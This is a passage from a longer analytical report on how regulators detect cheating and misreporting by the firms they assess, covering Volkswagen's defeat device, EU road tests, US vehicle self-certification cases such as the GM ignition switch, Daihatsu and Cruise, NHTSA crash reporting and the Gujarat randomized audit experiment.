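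In 2012, parts began to fail in customers' Volkswagens. The company's engineers suspected that the cars were staying in test mode for too long on the road, which put more stress on the exhaust system than it could take. They made the software better at recognising a test by adding a check on the steering wheel, which nobody turns during a dynamometer test. Volkswagen installed the new version in existing cars during maintenance and told American regulators and customers that the update would improve the cars.

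Many people at the company knew about the software, and some objected. In May 2006 an engineer warned colleagues that a function borrowed from Audi was "pure" cycle-beating and that they absolutely could not use it in America. That autumn, other engineers objected to a senior supervisor, who told them to continue and, in effect, not to get caught. More arguments followed in 2007 and again over the steering wheel check. An assessor who could interview these engineers in confidence might have learned about the device before the first car went on sale.

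### Three cars on the west coast

The study that exposed Volkswagen was originally intended to examine diesel cars in general. European Commission researchers had found that diesels on the road emitted, on average, four to seven times the European NOx limits. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, then hired West Virginia University to measure diesels under American driving conditions.

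Thompson, Carder and colleagues tested three recent models for *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (2014). They fitted each car with a portable emissions measurement system, which analyses the exhaust as the car drives. Their five routes included a motorway into Los Angeles, a mountain road, and the centres of San Diego and San Francisco. They also drove one car nearly 4,000 kilometres between California and Washington State, and had two tested on the dynamometer at CARB's laboratory.

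The researchers did not name the carmakers, but WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) later identified the two worst cars as Volkswagens. The NOx limit was 0.07 grams per mile, or about 0.043 grams per kilometre.

| Car | NOx on the road, compared with the limit | NOx in the laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen with a NOx trap | 15 to 35 times | 0.022 g/km, about half the limit |
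| Volkswagen with urea injection | 5 to 20 times | 0.016 g/km, just over a third of the limit |
| Another maker's diesel with urea injection | At or below the limit, except about 10 times on a hilly route | Not tested |

The researchers had dealt with several innocent explanations. They had scanned the cars for faults and found none, and had compared the portable instrument with laboratory equipment. They had also started each road test with a warm engine, which should have reduced NOx, since it is usually highest after a cold start. The third car showed that a diesel could meet the American limit in ordinary traffic.

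But none of this proved that anyone had cheated. The long-distance car met the limit on flat stretches of motorway under cruise control, so hills and traffic clearly mattered. Thompson and colleagues suggested that periodic cleaning of the soot filter caused some of the excess from the car with the NOx trap, and they confined their conclusions to the three vehicles. The legal limit applied to the laboratory cycles, so a high reading on a mountain road wasn't an offence in itself.

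Road results for new European diesels varied just as widely. ICCT (2014) found that the best car emitted NOx at the European limit and the worst emitted about 25 times as much. A year before Volkswagen confessed, the organisation called for type approval to include road tests.

### A year and a half of false explanations

Some Volkswagen employees learned of the West Virginia results in March 2014. Engineers formed a task force to prepare answers for the regulators, and in April it briefed a supervisor on the findings and the fines the company could face if the regulators discovered the device. Supervisors decided to hide the device while appearing to cooperate.

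CARB, working with the EPA, asked increasingly specific questions and ran more tests of its own. In October 2014 Volkswagen's staff blamed the discrepancy on driving patterns and technical problems. The company kept offering software and hardware repairs without mentioning the real cause.

Volkswagen could not sell its 2016 models without the regulators' approval, and the regulators threatened to withhold it. On 18 August 2015, Volkswagen supervisors approved a script for concealing the defeat device at a meeting with CARB. The next day an employee ignored the script and told CARB that some of the cars treated their emissions differently on a dynamometer than on the road. Volkswagen formally admitted to the defeat device on 3 September, and the EPA published its accusation on 18 September.

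That first notice covered roughly 482,000 American cars, according to DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations*. Adding the 3.0-litre models brought the total to about 590,000. The US Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion* lists penalties of $2.8 billion for the crimes and $1.5 billion for civil claims. Volkswagen had already agreed to pay about $11 billion to customers and to a fund for reducing NOx.

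The road study gave regulators reason to suspect the cars within a few months of testing. They then needed more than a year to get an explanation, even though they could block sales, because only Volkswagen and its suppliers knew how the software worked. The threat of heavy fines didn't make the company explain any sooner. By 2014 it already had hundreds of thousands of these cars on American roads and could be fined for each one, which also gave it a reason to stay quiet.

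### Why more of the same test would not have helped

Repeating a test is a good way to catch an ordinary defect. If, as in the earlier figures, an assessor catches 90% of visible defects and wrongly fails 10% of sound products, a car with an ordinary fault has a one in a thousand chance of passing three independent runs. Three passes therefore all but rule out an ordinary fault. But a car that recognises the test has a 73% chance of passing all three, the same as a clean car, so repeating the test can't distinguish between them, however many runs there are.

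A second official test cycle wouldn't necessarily have helped either, if its details were public. Contag and colleagues found versions of the software with settings that matched the supplementary American cycles as well as the main one. The settings in one version from December 2014 matched more than a dozen published cycles, including the laboratory test that Europe would adopt in 2017. Some of the settings were loose, so the match with the future test may have been accidental, but it would have been just as useful for cheating.

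CARB's investigation of the 3.0-litre cars comes closest to an experiment on what works. In January 2015 the board withheld approval of the 2016 models until Audi could confirm that they didn't have the problem found in the smaller cars. Audi's staff gave that assurance on 24 March, and CARB approved the cars the next day.

After Volkswagen's admission, the California Air Resources Board (CARB) told all carmakers on 25 September that it would screen their vehicles with new kinds of test cycle in addition to the standard ones. By 2 November it had found the same suspicious behaviour in an Audi A6 and a Volkswagen Touareg, as it told Volkswagen in *Defeat Device Screening* (2015). Tests by the EPA on another Touareg and by the Canadian government on a Porsche Cayenne gave similar results. Volkswagen issued a denial on 2 November, but Audi conceded on 19 November that the cars contained a defeat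 device.

The unfamiliar cycles had produced evidence in under six weeks. By then CARB had the advantage of already knowing what Volkswagen had done to the smaller engine. The Touareg had also failed the standard NOx test, so an ordinary retest would have revealed a problem with that car, though not the reason for it. Even so, the comparison with March is striking. The carmakers knew the screening was coming, but they couldn't easily rewrite software already in customers' cars to suit a test they hadn't prepared for.

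This makes the Volkswagen case quite different from PIP's, where an assessor needed purchasing records or a sample of the gel. A small university team was able to detect a Volkswagen's high emissions on the road with a few cars and a portable instrument, and it needed nobody's permission. Official testers lacked the freedom or the inclination to depart from the prescribed procedure.

Explaining the result is harder and requires an assessor to examine the car's software. Contag and colleagues wrote a program that searches engine software for Volkswagen's kind of test recognition. It analysed 924 versions, taking less than two minutes each on average, and flagged a potential defeat device in 406. The researchers had worked out what to look for with the help of technical documents that car enthusiasts trade online. An approval authority could have demanded these documents from the manufacturer.

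Their program has a serious limitation, because it searches for only one known design. The researchers had to identify a cruder device in a Fiat 500X by hand. It kept the engine's emissions low for about as long as an official test lasts, then let them rise. An authority that reads code will therefore still need road tests to decide which cars to examine more closely.

### Legal tuning and the cover it gave

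European regulators had known for years that diesels polluted more on the road than in the laboratory. The European Commission's research centre reported a significant gap in 2011, and in 2015 it emerged that cheating caused part of it.

Much of the rest came from tuning to the test, which can be legal. A maker knows which speeds, temperatures and loads the test covers, so it concentrates its engineering effort on those and prepares the test car as favourably as the rules allow. The car doesn't detect the test, and it would behave the same way for a customer who drove exactly like the test, but most customers don't drive that way.

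Fuel use shows how large the effect can get. The official figures for carbon dioxide, which is directly proportional to the fuel a car burns, come from the laboratory. The ICCT has compared them with estimates from Spritmonitor.de, a German website where drivers record their fuel use. These are its averages for new cars in the EU, as the European Court of Auditors reproduces them, with the gap worked out from them:

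| Year | Official CO2 (g/km) | Estimated CO2 on the road (g/km) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 170 | 182 | 7% |
| 2006 | 162 | 182 | 12% |
| 2011 | 136 | 168 | 24% |
| 2016 | 118 | 165 | 40% |

Official emissions fell by 52 grams over the whole period and estimated road emissions by 17, so about two-thirds of the official improvement appeared only in the laboratory. Drivers who record their fuel use may not be typical, which could distort the estimated gap in a single year but is unlikely to explain why the gap widened so steadily.

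The timing suggests a motive. In 2009 the EU set its first compulsory carbon dioxide targets for carmakers and measured compliance with the laboratory figures, which gave carmakers a strong reason to lower those figures in particular. Between 2011 and 2016 the laboratory figures dropped by another 18 grams, while the road estimate dropped by 3. Other things may have changed as well, such as how much equipment cars carried.

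Legal tuning made cheating harder to spot. If every car had met its NOx limit on the road, one that emitted 20 times the limit would have caused an immediate scandal. Because most diesels exceeded the limit, such a car only seemed worse than the rest. Drivers also couldn't see NOx emissions, whereas they could notice high fuel use when refuelling.

The boundary between tuning and cheating was also disputed. After the American revelations, the British, German and French governments road-tested almost 150 diesel models, and about 90% exceeded the legal NOx limit. The average was more than six times the limit, according to an article from the University of Michigan. Many makers didn't deny that their cars reduced emission controls on the road, but said the law allowed it because European rules, like American ones, had an exemption for protecting the engine.

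Some of these claims were probably sound, because an engine climbing a mountain under full load may need protection. But an exemption shouldn't cover most ordinary driving. In a 2025 talk, Felix Domke and Burger described what Domke had learned from reverse-engineering the software of dozens of engine controllers. More often than not, courts had ruled that the suspicious logic he found was a defeat device.

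### What Europe changed

The EU now requires a car model to pass both a laboratory test and a road test before approving it. The current laboratory test was introduced in September 2017, with a cycle meant to be closer to real driving. The road test, which measures "real driving emissions" with portable instruments, began the same year and, according to the Japanese transport research institute JTTRI, became compulsory for all new vehicles in September 2019.

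Legislators allowed new diesel cars to emit more NOx in the road test than in the laboratory test. The laboratory limit was 80 milligrams per kilometre, while the temporary road limit was 168, up from 128 in the original proposal. Even so, the European Court of Auditors concluded in 2019 that the road test had significantly reduced NOx from new diesel cars.

Repairing the old cars achieved much less. Manufacturers had recalled more than 10 million vehicles of various brands by then, and the limited data suggested only a small effect on NOx. A better test can improve new models, but it can do little about an engine designed ten years ago around a weaker test.

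The EU also changed who checks cars. Its new vehicle approval law, Regulation 2018/858, lets the European Commission test cars itself, review the work of national authorities, suspend or withdraw approvals, and impose penalties. Member states must test cars already in use, and independent third parties may run emissions tests. These powers address a weakness that the parliamentary hearings exposed, because others can now check the work of a national authority that never looked beyond the official test.

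How well this works depends on how much testing governments do. The auditors warned that the cost of the official tests might deter independent groups. They also expected makers to find new leeway in the laboratory procedure, and possibly to tune cars to the road test, which covers only certain conditions. A car could meet the limit under those conditions and pollute heavily under others. The auditors suggested testing cars in use under conditions that the official road test doesn't cover.

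Plug-in hybrids, which run partly on a rechargeable battery and partly on fuel, have a different problem. Their official fuel consumption figure combines a measurement with a charged battery and one with an empty battery, weighted by how much of their driving the regulator assumes people do on electricity. Even if both measurements are accurate and the maker is honest, the figure will be too low if drivers plug in less often than assumed. To correct it, the regulator needs records of how much fuel and electricity the cars use once people own them, because neither a surprise test nor an inspection of the software would show how often drivers plug in.

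## Vehicle safety: makers who test and report on themselves

Volkswagen needed a government certificate for its cars' exhaust before it could sell them in the United States, but every carmaker that sells there certifies its own brakes, seat belts and airbags. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) writes the rules for these, the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards. NHTSA reminds companies that write to it that it doesn't approve or certify vehicles, though it does test some of them later.

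Japan, like the EU, requires approval before sale, but its approvals also turned out to depend on the makers' own tests.

### What an American certificate promises

A maker certifies that its vehicle meets every applicable standard. The standards include test procedures, but NHTSA (2020) restated its longstanding position that these procedures govern the agency's own testing. The maker can rely on simulations or engineering analysis instead, and it may certify a vehicle that couldn't go through the official test. By law, a maker may not issue a certificate if, using reasonable care, it has reason to know that the certificate is false or misleading in an important respect.

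NHTSA checks vehicles afterwards. Its compliance office buys new vehicles and tests them at random, as NHTSA's *OVSC Mission* describes. A separate office investigates defects, which can be dangerous even in a car that meets every standard. If the agency finds a violation or a defect, it can order a recall, and the maker must then notify owners and repair the cars for free.

Companies that don't answer NHTSA's questions face fines of up to $27,874 a day, with a maximum of $139,356,994 for a related series of violations. People who falsify or withhold information can go to prison for up to 15 years. The maximum fine is roughly the price of 3,500 cars at $40,000 each, so a large carmaker probably worries more about recalls and about lawsuits, which injured people can bring even if the car met every federal standard.

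*Homologation part two*, an explainer in the car magazine The Intercooler, compares self-certification to drunk driving, because drivers decide for themselves whether they're fit to drive and hear from the police only if something goes wrong. The comparison is unfair to carmakers, who do a lot of testing, but it's right about the timing, since fines, recalls and lawsuits all come after somebody has found the fault.

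### A taxi with no brake pedal

Tesla began carrying paying passengers in its Cybercab in Austin, Texas, on 3 September 2026. The car has no permanently attached brake pedal, accelerator, steering wheel or mirrors. Tesla certified it as meeting all applicable standards, and NHTSA opened an audit the same day. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) puts the number of vehicles concerned at about 1,000.

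One federal standard requires a foot control for the service brakes, Rivers (2026) notes in *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards*. Tesla may have decided that rules written for human drivers don't apply to a driverless car. NHTSA's *Special Order Directed to Tesla, Inc* (2026) told the company to list every standard it had set aside on such grounds and give its reasons. It also asked whether Tesla had fitted temporary controls to certify the car and then removed them.

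The order contains 21 requests, and a responsible Tesla officer has to swear that the answers are complete. One request covers any information suggesting that the car doesn't comply, including results that Tesla had dismissed as failed or invalid tests. That is close to the full count of tests an assessor needs to rule out selective disclosure.

NHTSA gave Tesla until 30 October to reply. According to Rivers, the public version of the reply is one sentence declaring the entire file confidential. NHTSA can read the answers, but outside engineers cannot check them.

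Tesla could have petitioned NHTSA for permission, as Zoox, a rival robotaxi company, did. Zoox got permission in July (Stan, *Tesla self-certified the Cybercab. NHTSA is now investigating*, 2026). Tesla has a fair point if it thinks some of the rules are out of date, because NHTSA is rewriting the ones on brake pedals and mirrors. But the agency says the existing standards apply until it finishes (Xinhua, *U.S. regulator opens probe into Tesla Cybercab self-certification*, 2026). Self-certification let Tesla decide first which rules its car could ignore, and passengers were already riding in the car when NHTSA asked how Tesla had decided.

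### GM's ignition switch

General Motors (GM) fitted the Chevrolet Cobalt and other small cars with an ignition switch that turned too easily. A heavy key ring or a knock from the driver's knee could move the key out of the "run" position, which stalled the engine and disabled the airbags. A random compliance test would probably have missed the defect, since testers have no reason to bump the key.

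Accidents linked to the switch had begun by 2005, and GM officials knew by the spring of 2012 that it was causing deaths, as Courthouse News reported. They took another 20 months to tell NHTSA, while the company assured consumers there was no safety concern. In *General Motors Agrees to Deferred Prosecution Agreement and a $900 Million Forfeiture*, the US Transportation Department's inspector general dates the disclosure to about February 2014.

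In 2006 a GM engineer approved a stronger version of the switch but left the part number unchanged, so anyone reading the parts records would have thought old and new Cobalts had the same switch. GM's own investigators were puzzled that the newer cars didn't have the problem.

The change came to light through a lawsuit by the parents of Brooke Melton, who died in a Cobalt in Georgia in 2010. In 2013 an engineer working for their lawyer took apart older and newer switches and saw that they were different. NHTSA could have done the same, or demanded GM's design records, but it needed a reason to look at that part. It had received complaints and crash reports over the years without opening a formal investigation. Michigan Public (2015) notes that the agency faced criticism for not catching the defect.

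GM's count of the deaths was also far too low. By September 2015 it had acknowledged 15, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Manhattan US Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against General Motors* (2015). IndustryWeek's *GM Reaches Settlement After Criminal Ignition Probe* (2015) gives 124 deaths and 275 serious injuries, the numbers accepted by a compensation fund that GM paid for and an outside lawyer ran. Part of the difference is that the fund required less proof that the switch was to blame, but an eightfold gap is still a good reason not to leave the count to the maker.

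NHTSA fined GM $35 million, then the legal maximum, in May 2014. In September 2015 GM admitted that it had failed to disclose the ignition-switch defect and had misled consumers, agreed to pay $900 million, and accepted an independent monitor. Prosecutors charged no individuals. GM recalled 2.6 million cars over the defect, yet its American sales rose by 5.3% in 2014, as Michigan Public reported. The market was growing that year, so GM may have lost some customers over the scandal, but evidently too few to deter another company from concealing a defect.

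### Daihatsu and the tests behind Japan's approvals

In Japan, the transport ministry must approve a car model before the maker can mass-produce and sell it in the ordinary way. But for many of the tests, the ministry accepted the maker's own measurements.

Daihatsu, a Toyota subsidiary that makes small cars, admitted in April 2023 that it had rigged side-collision tests. The admission followed a whistleblower's report and concerned 88,000 cars made in Thailand and Malaysia, according to CarSifu's *Toyota vows reform after affiliate Daihatsu caught in safety scandal*. Daihatsu then commissioned an outside committee, which on 20 December reported 174 further irregularities in 25 categories of test, affecting 64 models and three engines, according to Toyota's *Notice of Additional Procedural Irregularities by Daihatsu in Certification Applications* (2023). Toyota, Mazda and Subaru had sold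 some of these models under their own names.

Fortune (2023) reported that the irregularities at Daihatsu went back to 1989 and became more common from 2014. In some cases, staff falsified test results. In others, they set off an airbag with a timer during a crash test, although in the cars on sale a sensor had to detect the collision. Such a test may show that an airbag protects a passenger once it has inflated, but not that it will inflate. An inspector watching the test might have noticed the timer, but an official reading the results afterwards had almost no chance of doing so.

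The committee's chair, Makoto Kaiami, blamed the cheating on pressure for results and on staff being unable to report problems up the chain of command. At Volkswagen, supervisors knew about the cheating and ordered it to continue. At Daihatsu, the committee found no sign that senior managers had planned the fraud, although it held them responsible for the conditions that led to it. Heavy fines are unlikely to deter cheating like Daihatsu's, because the managers who fear the fines don't know about the cheating, and the engineers who do know are more afraid of missing a deadline.

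Daihatsu stopped shipping all its models. In January 2024 the ministry moved to withdraw its approval of three of them, and it retested others before letting sales resume. Most met the standards, and Toyota said it knew of no accidents connected with the irregularities. So the harm seems to have been much smaller than at GM, even though the false test results had gone undetected for far longer.

After Daihatsu, the ministry told 85 companies to check their own past applications. In June 2024 it announced that Toyota, Honda, Mazda, Suzuki and Yamaha had found irregularities. Toyota reported them in seven models and argued that some of its tests had been stricter than the rules required. In one rear-end collision test, it had used an 1,800-kilogram trolley instead of the prescribed 1,100-kilogram one. That's a reasonable defence of the car's safety, but it doesn't apply to everything Toyota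 disclosed. When an engine fell short of its target power in a test, for instance, staff had adjusted its control computer until the engine reached the target.

Ministry officials then inspected Toyota themselves instead of relying on what the company chose to send, and found violations in seven more models, which they announced in July. Toyota's own review had missed these models, half of all those affected, even though national attention gave it a strong reason to be thorough.

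One advantage of approval before sale was that Japan's ministry could halt sales by withdrawing a document, without first proving that a car was dangerous. But its approvals were only as reliable as the tests behind them, and for more than thirty years nobody outside Daihatsu noticed that some of those tests were false.

### Which system produces safer cars?

The closest thing to a direct comparison is *Comparing motor-vehicle crash risk of EU and US vehicles* (Flannagan et al., 2018). It used detailed records of real crashes in Europe and the US to build one statistical model of serious injury risk for European cars and another for American cars, then applied both models to the same sets of crashes. European cars probably protected people better in front and side impacts, and American cars did better in rollovers.

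This is weak evidence about who should do the certifying. European and American cars have to meet different standards, and an American standard on roof strength would help in a rollover whether a carmaker or an official signed the certificate. Independent crash ratings also push makers to exceed the legal minimum in both places. The study does support the narrower claim that self-certification hasn't made American cars worse in every respect.

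A better way to compare the two systems would be to buy cars from ordinary dealers in both places, test each against the standards it's supposed to meet, and count the failures. Even that wouldn't have found the fault in GM's switch, because no standard tested for it.

### What Cruise showed its regulators

On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a robotaxi company owned mostly by GM. The Cruise car ran her over and stopped. Its software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact and made the car pull over, dragging her about 20 feet (six metres) while she was trapped underneath (Fortune, 2024).

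The next day Cruise's staff met city, state and federal officials. In early communications with some regulators, the company correctly said that the car had stopped after hitting the woman, but didn't mention that its software had then moved the car again and made her injuries worse. An official who heard this account would have pictured an accident that another driver had caused and that the robotaxi had handled about as well as anyone could.

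Cruise had a 45-second video that showed the dragging. According to Cruise, its staff played or tried to play the video at the meetings, but a poor internet connection interrupted it, and nobody explained aloud what the officials might have missed. The California Department of Motor Vehicles said it had seen only the part up to the first stop. It heard about the dragging from another government agency, and on 24 October it suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars. The state's Public Utilities Commission, which licensed the taxi service, complained that Cruise had given it no video, as InsideEVs reported.

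Officials needed a copy of the video and the car's data log to study at their own pace, but the company they were supposed to be checking gave them a presentation instead.

Cruise and GM hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate. Its lawyers interviewed 88 employees and contractors, reviewed more than 200,000 documents, and produced a 195-page report in January 2024. Some employees knew about the dragging but didn't tell the colleagues who were to brief the regulators, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). The lawyers blamed poor leadership, mistakes in judgment, and an "us versus them" attitude toward government.

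The firm concluded that the evidence so far did not establish that anyone at Cruise had intended to mislead regulators in the briefings. Axios reported this as a finding that no one had intended to, which is a stronger claim. Smith (2024), a law professor who writes about automated driving, pointed out that the firm's clients included both Cruise and GM, and that its report quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but doesn't mention GM's.

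The official penalties came later and were small:

- In 2024 the Public Utilities Commission approved a settlement of $112,500.
- In September 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million for incomplete crash reports.
- In November 2024 Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report to influence NHTSA's investigation, and agreed to pay $500,000.

The November admission is hard to reconcile with the milder impression the law firm's report left ten months earlier. However, the lawyers' conclusion about intent covered the spoken briefings, while the prosecutors' case concerned a written report. Losing the permits hurt Cruise far more than the roughly $2.1 million it paid. The company never again carried paying passengers without a driver, and GM stopped funding its robotaxis in December 2024.

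### Counting crashes when the maker files the reports

Cruise filed its false report under a system that NHTSA set up in 2021 to monitor automated driving. No federal standard tests whether automated driving software drives well, so the agency ordered companies to report their vehicles' crashes. It issued the current version of the order, *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01*, in April 2025 for three years.

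NHTSA distinguishes between automated driving systems, which do all the driving at least some of the time, and "Level 2" systems, such as Tesla's Autopilot, which steer and brake while a human driver stays responsible. A crash counts if the system was on at any point in the 30 seconds before impact, so a company can't avoid reporting it because the software handed back control at the last moment.

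| | Automated driving systems | Level 2 driver assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Death, hospital treatment, airbag deployment, or a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user struck | Within five days | Within five days |
| Vehicle towed away, with none of the above | Within five days | No report |
| Other property damage, usually above $1,000 | By the 15th of the next month | No report |

The five days start when the company has notice of a crash from any source, including a news story or a customer's complaint, even if it has not verified the facts. The 2025 amendment removed the one-day deadline that earlier versions set for the most serious crashes (Mayer Brown, 2025). It also dropped the requirement to report Level 2 crashes that qualified only because a vehicle was towed.

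The longer deadline is easy to defend, since a company may not know much after one day. That doesn't excuse Cruise, because some of its staff knew about the dragging within a day. The bigger weakness is that companies may not report all their crashes. Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* (2025) says the amendment doesn't really address this.

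In August 2025 NHTSA opened an inquiry into crash reports that Tesla had submitted several months or more after the crashes, although most were due within one or five days. Shepardson (2025) covered the announcement in *US probing delays in Tesla crash reports involving driver assistance systems*. Tesla had submitted some reports in a single batch and others a few at a time. According to NHTSA's opening notice (2025), Tesla blamed a problem with its data collection and said it had fixed the problem.

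The agency followed up in September with NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), which lists more than 120 suspect reports. It asked when Tesla first heard of each crash, who had found it and how, and when the company's reporting systems had failed since August 2021. It had also received information that owners had told Tesla, through complaints or warranty claims, about other crashes that Tesla may never have reported. These possible omissions matter most because the agency can spot a late report from the two dates on it, but can learn of an unreported crash only from owners, police or the press.

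In November 2025 Tesla asked NHTSA to keep parts of its first response confidential, in a letter titled *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025).

Tesla also keeps most details of its crashes from the public. NHTSA lets companies claim confidentiality for only three items in a crash report: the software version, whether the car was operating where its maker intended, and the narrative of what happened. Lambert (2026), in *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data*, found that Tesla withholds the narrative in 99.9% of its reports, while GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota withhold almost none. He has been matching the remaining details, such as the city, the time and the car model, with local news stories to identify fatal crashes. NHTSA still gets the full text, so withholding it from the public mainly makes it harder for outsiders to notice defects the regulator has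 missed.

Tesla accounts for about 85% of all Level 2 crash reports, or nearly 4,000 crashes, but this doesn't show that its system is more dangerous than others. Lambert, otherwise very critical of the company, thinks its drivers probably cover more miles with driver assistance on than any other maker's. Tesla's cars also send data back to the company, so it may learn of crashes that a maker of less connected cars never hears about. Afssaps had the same difficulty comparing brands of breast implant.

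To turn crash counts into rates, NHTSA needs to know how many vehicles each company has on the road and how far they drive with the system on. In 2025 it planned a permanent rule that might require companies to report fleet sizes and miles travelled, according to Mondaq's *NHTSA to propose rule codifying crash reporting requirements*. The makers would supply those numbers too, but they would be easier to check than an unreported crash, because states register vehicles and record their mileage when ownership changes.

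## Who chooses and pays the assessor: audit trials in Gujarat and audits of hiring software in New York

TÜV Rheinland's customer was PIP, the company it was supposed to check. Most private assessors are paid by the companies they assess, but scandals are poor evidence of how much this matters, because nobody knows what an auditor paid by someone else would have reported about the same factory. Four economists tested this in the Indian state of Gujarat, where the pollution regulator let them change the rules for half the plants in an audit scheme. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes what happened over two years.

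### How plants in Gujarat bought their audits

Gujarat's High Court introduced the audits in 1996 because government inspections did not seem to be controlling pollution. Each plant with a high potential to pollute had to hire a certified auditor. The auditor visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the waste water and chimney gases, and sent a report to the plant and the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

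The rules looked strict. Audit teams needed relevant degrees and a new certificate every two years, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. The board could strike off auditors who filed false reports and close plants that filed no report.

Yet the regulator, the auditors and the plants all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable, and the low prices plants paid may explain why. An honest audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost roughly 40,000 rupees (about $800). Plants reported paying 24,000 on average, and auditors and plants both said that 10,000 to 15,000 could buy a report. At those prices, many auditors can't have been taking all the samples.

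### Four changes at once

The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities. The researchers randomly chose 233 of them for a new set of rules and left the other 240 under the old ones. The new rules differed in four ways:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
- The auditor received a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover a typical audit and leave a small profit.
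- Staff from engineering colleges back-checked a random 20% of the auditor's readings. They arrived unannounced, typically about ten days after the audit, and measured the same pollutants in the same places.
- In the second year, the fee depended on how closely the auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so the average fee stayed the same.

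Near the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked a sample of plants audited under the old rules. The auditors of those plants didn't know that anyone might repeat their measurements.

### Why readings just below the limit gave the auditors away

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 73% of plants emitted between 75% and 100% of the legal limit for particulates, the fine solids in smoke. They reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit.

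The bunching just below the limit appeared only in the auditors' reports. When back-checkers measured emissions again, they found only 19% of plants in that narrow band and 59% over the limit. Real emissions could bunch there for innocent reasons. Cleaning smoke costs money, so plants might do just enough of it to pass, or the regulator might have set the limit at a level that most plants could barely meet. In either case, the back-checkers would have found the same bunching as the auditors.

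An auditor who makes up a reading has good reason to choose one just below the limit, because it passes the plant without looking suspiciously low. Auditors seem to have done this even for some very clean plants, since the back-checks found more very low readings than the auditors had reported. Those plants had no excess pollution to hide, so the auditors were probably just saving themselves the cost of measuring.

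The same thing happened with other pollutants. These figures, worked out from the researchers' estimates, cover all the air and water pollutants together:

| | Within the limit, according to auditors | Within the limit, according to back-checks | Just below the limit, according to auditors | Just below the limit, according to back-checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old rules | 85% | 56% | 37% | 10% |
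| New rules | 67% | 62% | 18% | 9% |

The gap between the auditors and the back-checkers shrank from 29 percentage points to 5, so the new rules removed about 80% of the false passes. But auditors still reported twice as many readings just below the limit as the back-checkers did, so some false reporting continued.

Back-checks also show how much a pass lowered the chance that a reading was over the limit. Under the old rules, 44% of all readings were actually over the limit, as were about 34% of the readings auditors passed, assuming they rarely failed a clean reading by mistake. Under the new rules, the figures were 38% and about 8%.

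To test whether the new rules had simply attracted more honest auditors, Duflo and colleagues took the 15 audit firms that worked under both sets of rules in the second year and compared each firm with itself. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit when it worked under the new rules.

Advance notice probably doesn't explain much of the gap between the auditors' readings and those from unannounced back-checks. Plants knew when the auditor was coming and could have run their filters harder that day, which would make an honest audit look false. But plants under the new rules had the same notice and at least as much reason to use it, and the gap nearly disappeared at those plants.

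### What happened to the pollution

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured emissions at plants in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new rules. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study by J-PAL, the research centre to which the four economists belong, puts the reduction at 28%. The reduction was mostly in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

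The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance. The plants that cleaned up were mainly the dirtiest, which had the most to fear from an honest report. When the board's own inspectors found a plant emitting more than ten times the limit, the board threatened to close it or cut off its power in over 70% of cases. For plants less than 50% over the limit, it did so in under 10% of cases.

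Part of the average difference comes from a few extremely dirty plants under the old rules. Capping the most extreme readings reduces the effect to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, although other measurements at those plants suggest that the readings were real. The researchers estimate, very roughly, that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits worth $7,300.

### Which of the changes did the work

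The experiment tested the four changes as a package, because there were too few plants to test each one separately. There is some indirect evidence for two of them.

The accuracy bonus began only in the second year. During the first year, the pollution that auditors reported under the new rules fell, probably because the plants were getting cleaner. At the start of the second year it jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation, while reported pollution under the old rules stayed flat. The timing suggests that the bonus caused the jump, but auditors also learned at that point how their first-year readings compared with the back-checks, and some may have become more careful because they now knew their readings were being checked.

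The evidence on back-checks comes from the plants under the old rules. When the colleges began back-checking those plants, auditors whose clients had recently been checked became more accurate. Duflo and colleagues call this evidence tentative.

The higher fee probably wouldn't have worked alone. Audit firms that earned more under the new rules kept filing false reports in audits still done under the old rules, so the extra income didn't make them honest in general. Without back-checks, an auditor could also have kept the extra money and made up the readings as before.

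The data don't isolate the effect of random assignment or of payment from a central pool, the two changes that took the choice of auditor and the payment away from the plant. The case for them rests on reasoning about incentives. If plants could still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still win business, and back-checks would have to work against it. This reasoning is convincing, but J-PAL goes a little beyond the experimental evidence when it credits the improvement to making auditors "more independent", because auditors also became more closely supervised and the separate evidence favours supervision.

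Gujarat changed its audit rules in 2015. Software now assigns auditors to plants at random, each plant pays a fixed fee, and the auditors' work must be double-checked, according to J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution*. J-PAL doesn't list the accuracy bonus among the changes Gujarat adopted, although it is one of the two parts of the tested reforms that have some evidence of their own.

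### Choosing auditors at random and inspections by suspicion

*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports a second experiment by the same economists, this time with the regulator's own inspectors, who don't depend on the plants for business. The researchers doubled the rate of inspections at some plants and required the extra visits to be random. Compliance rose only slightly.

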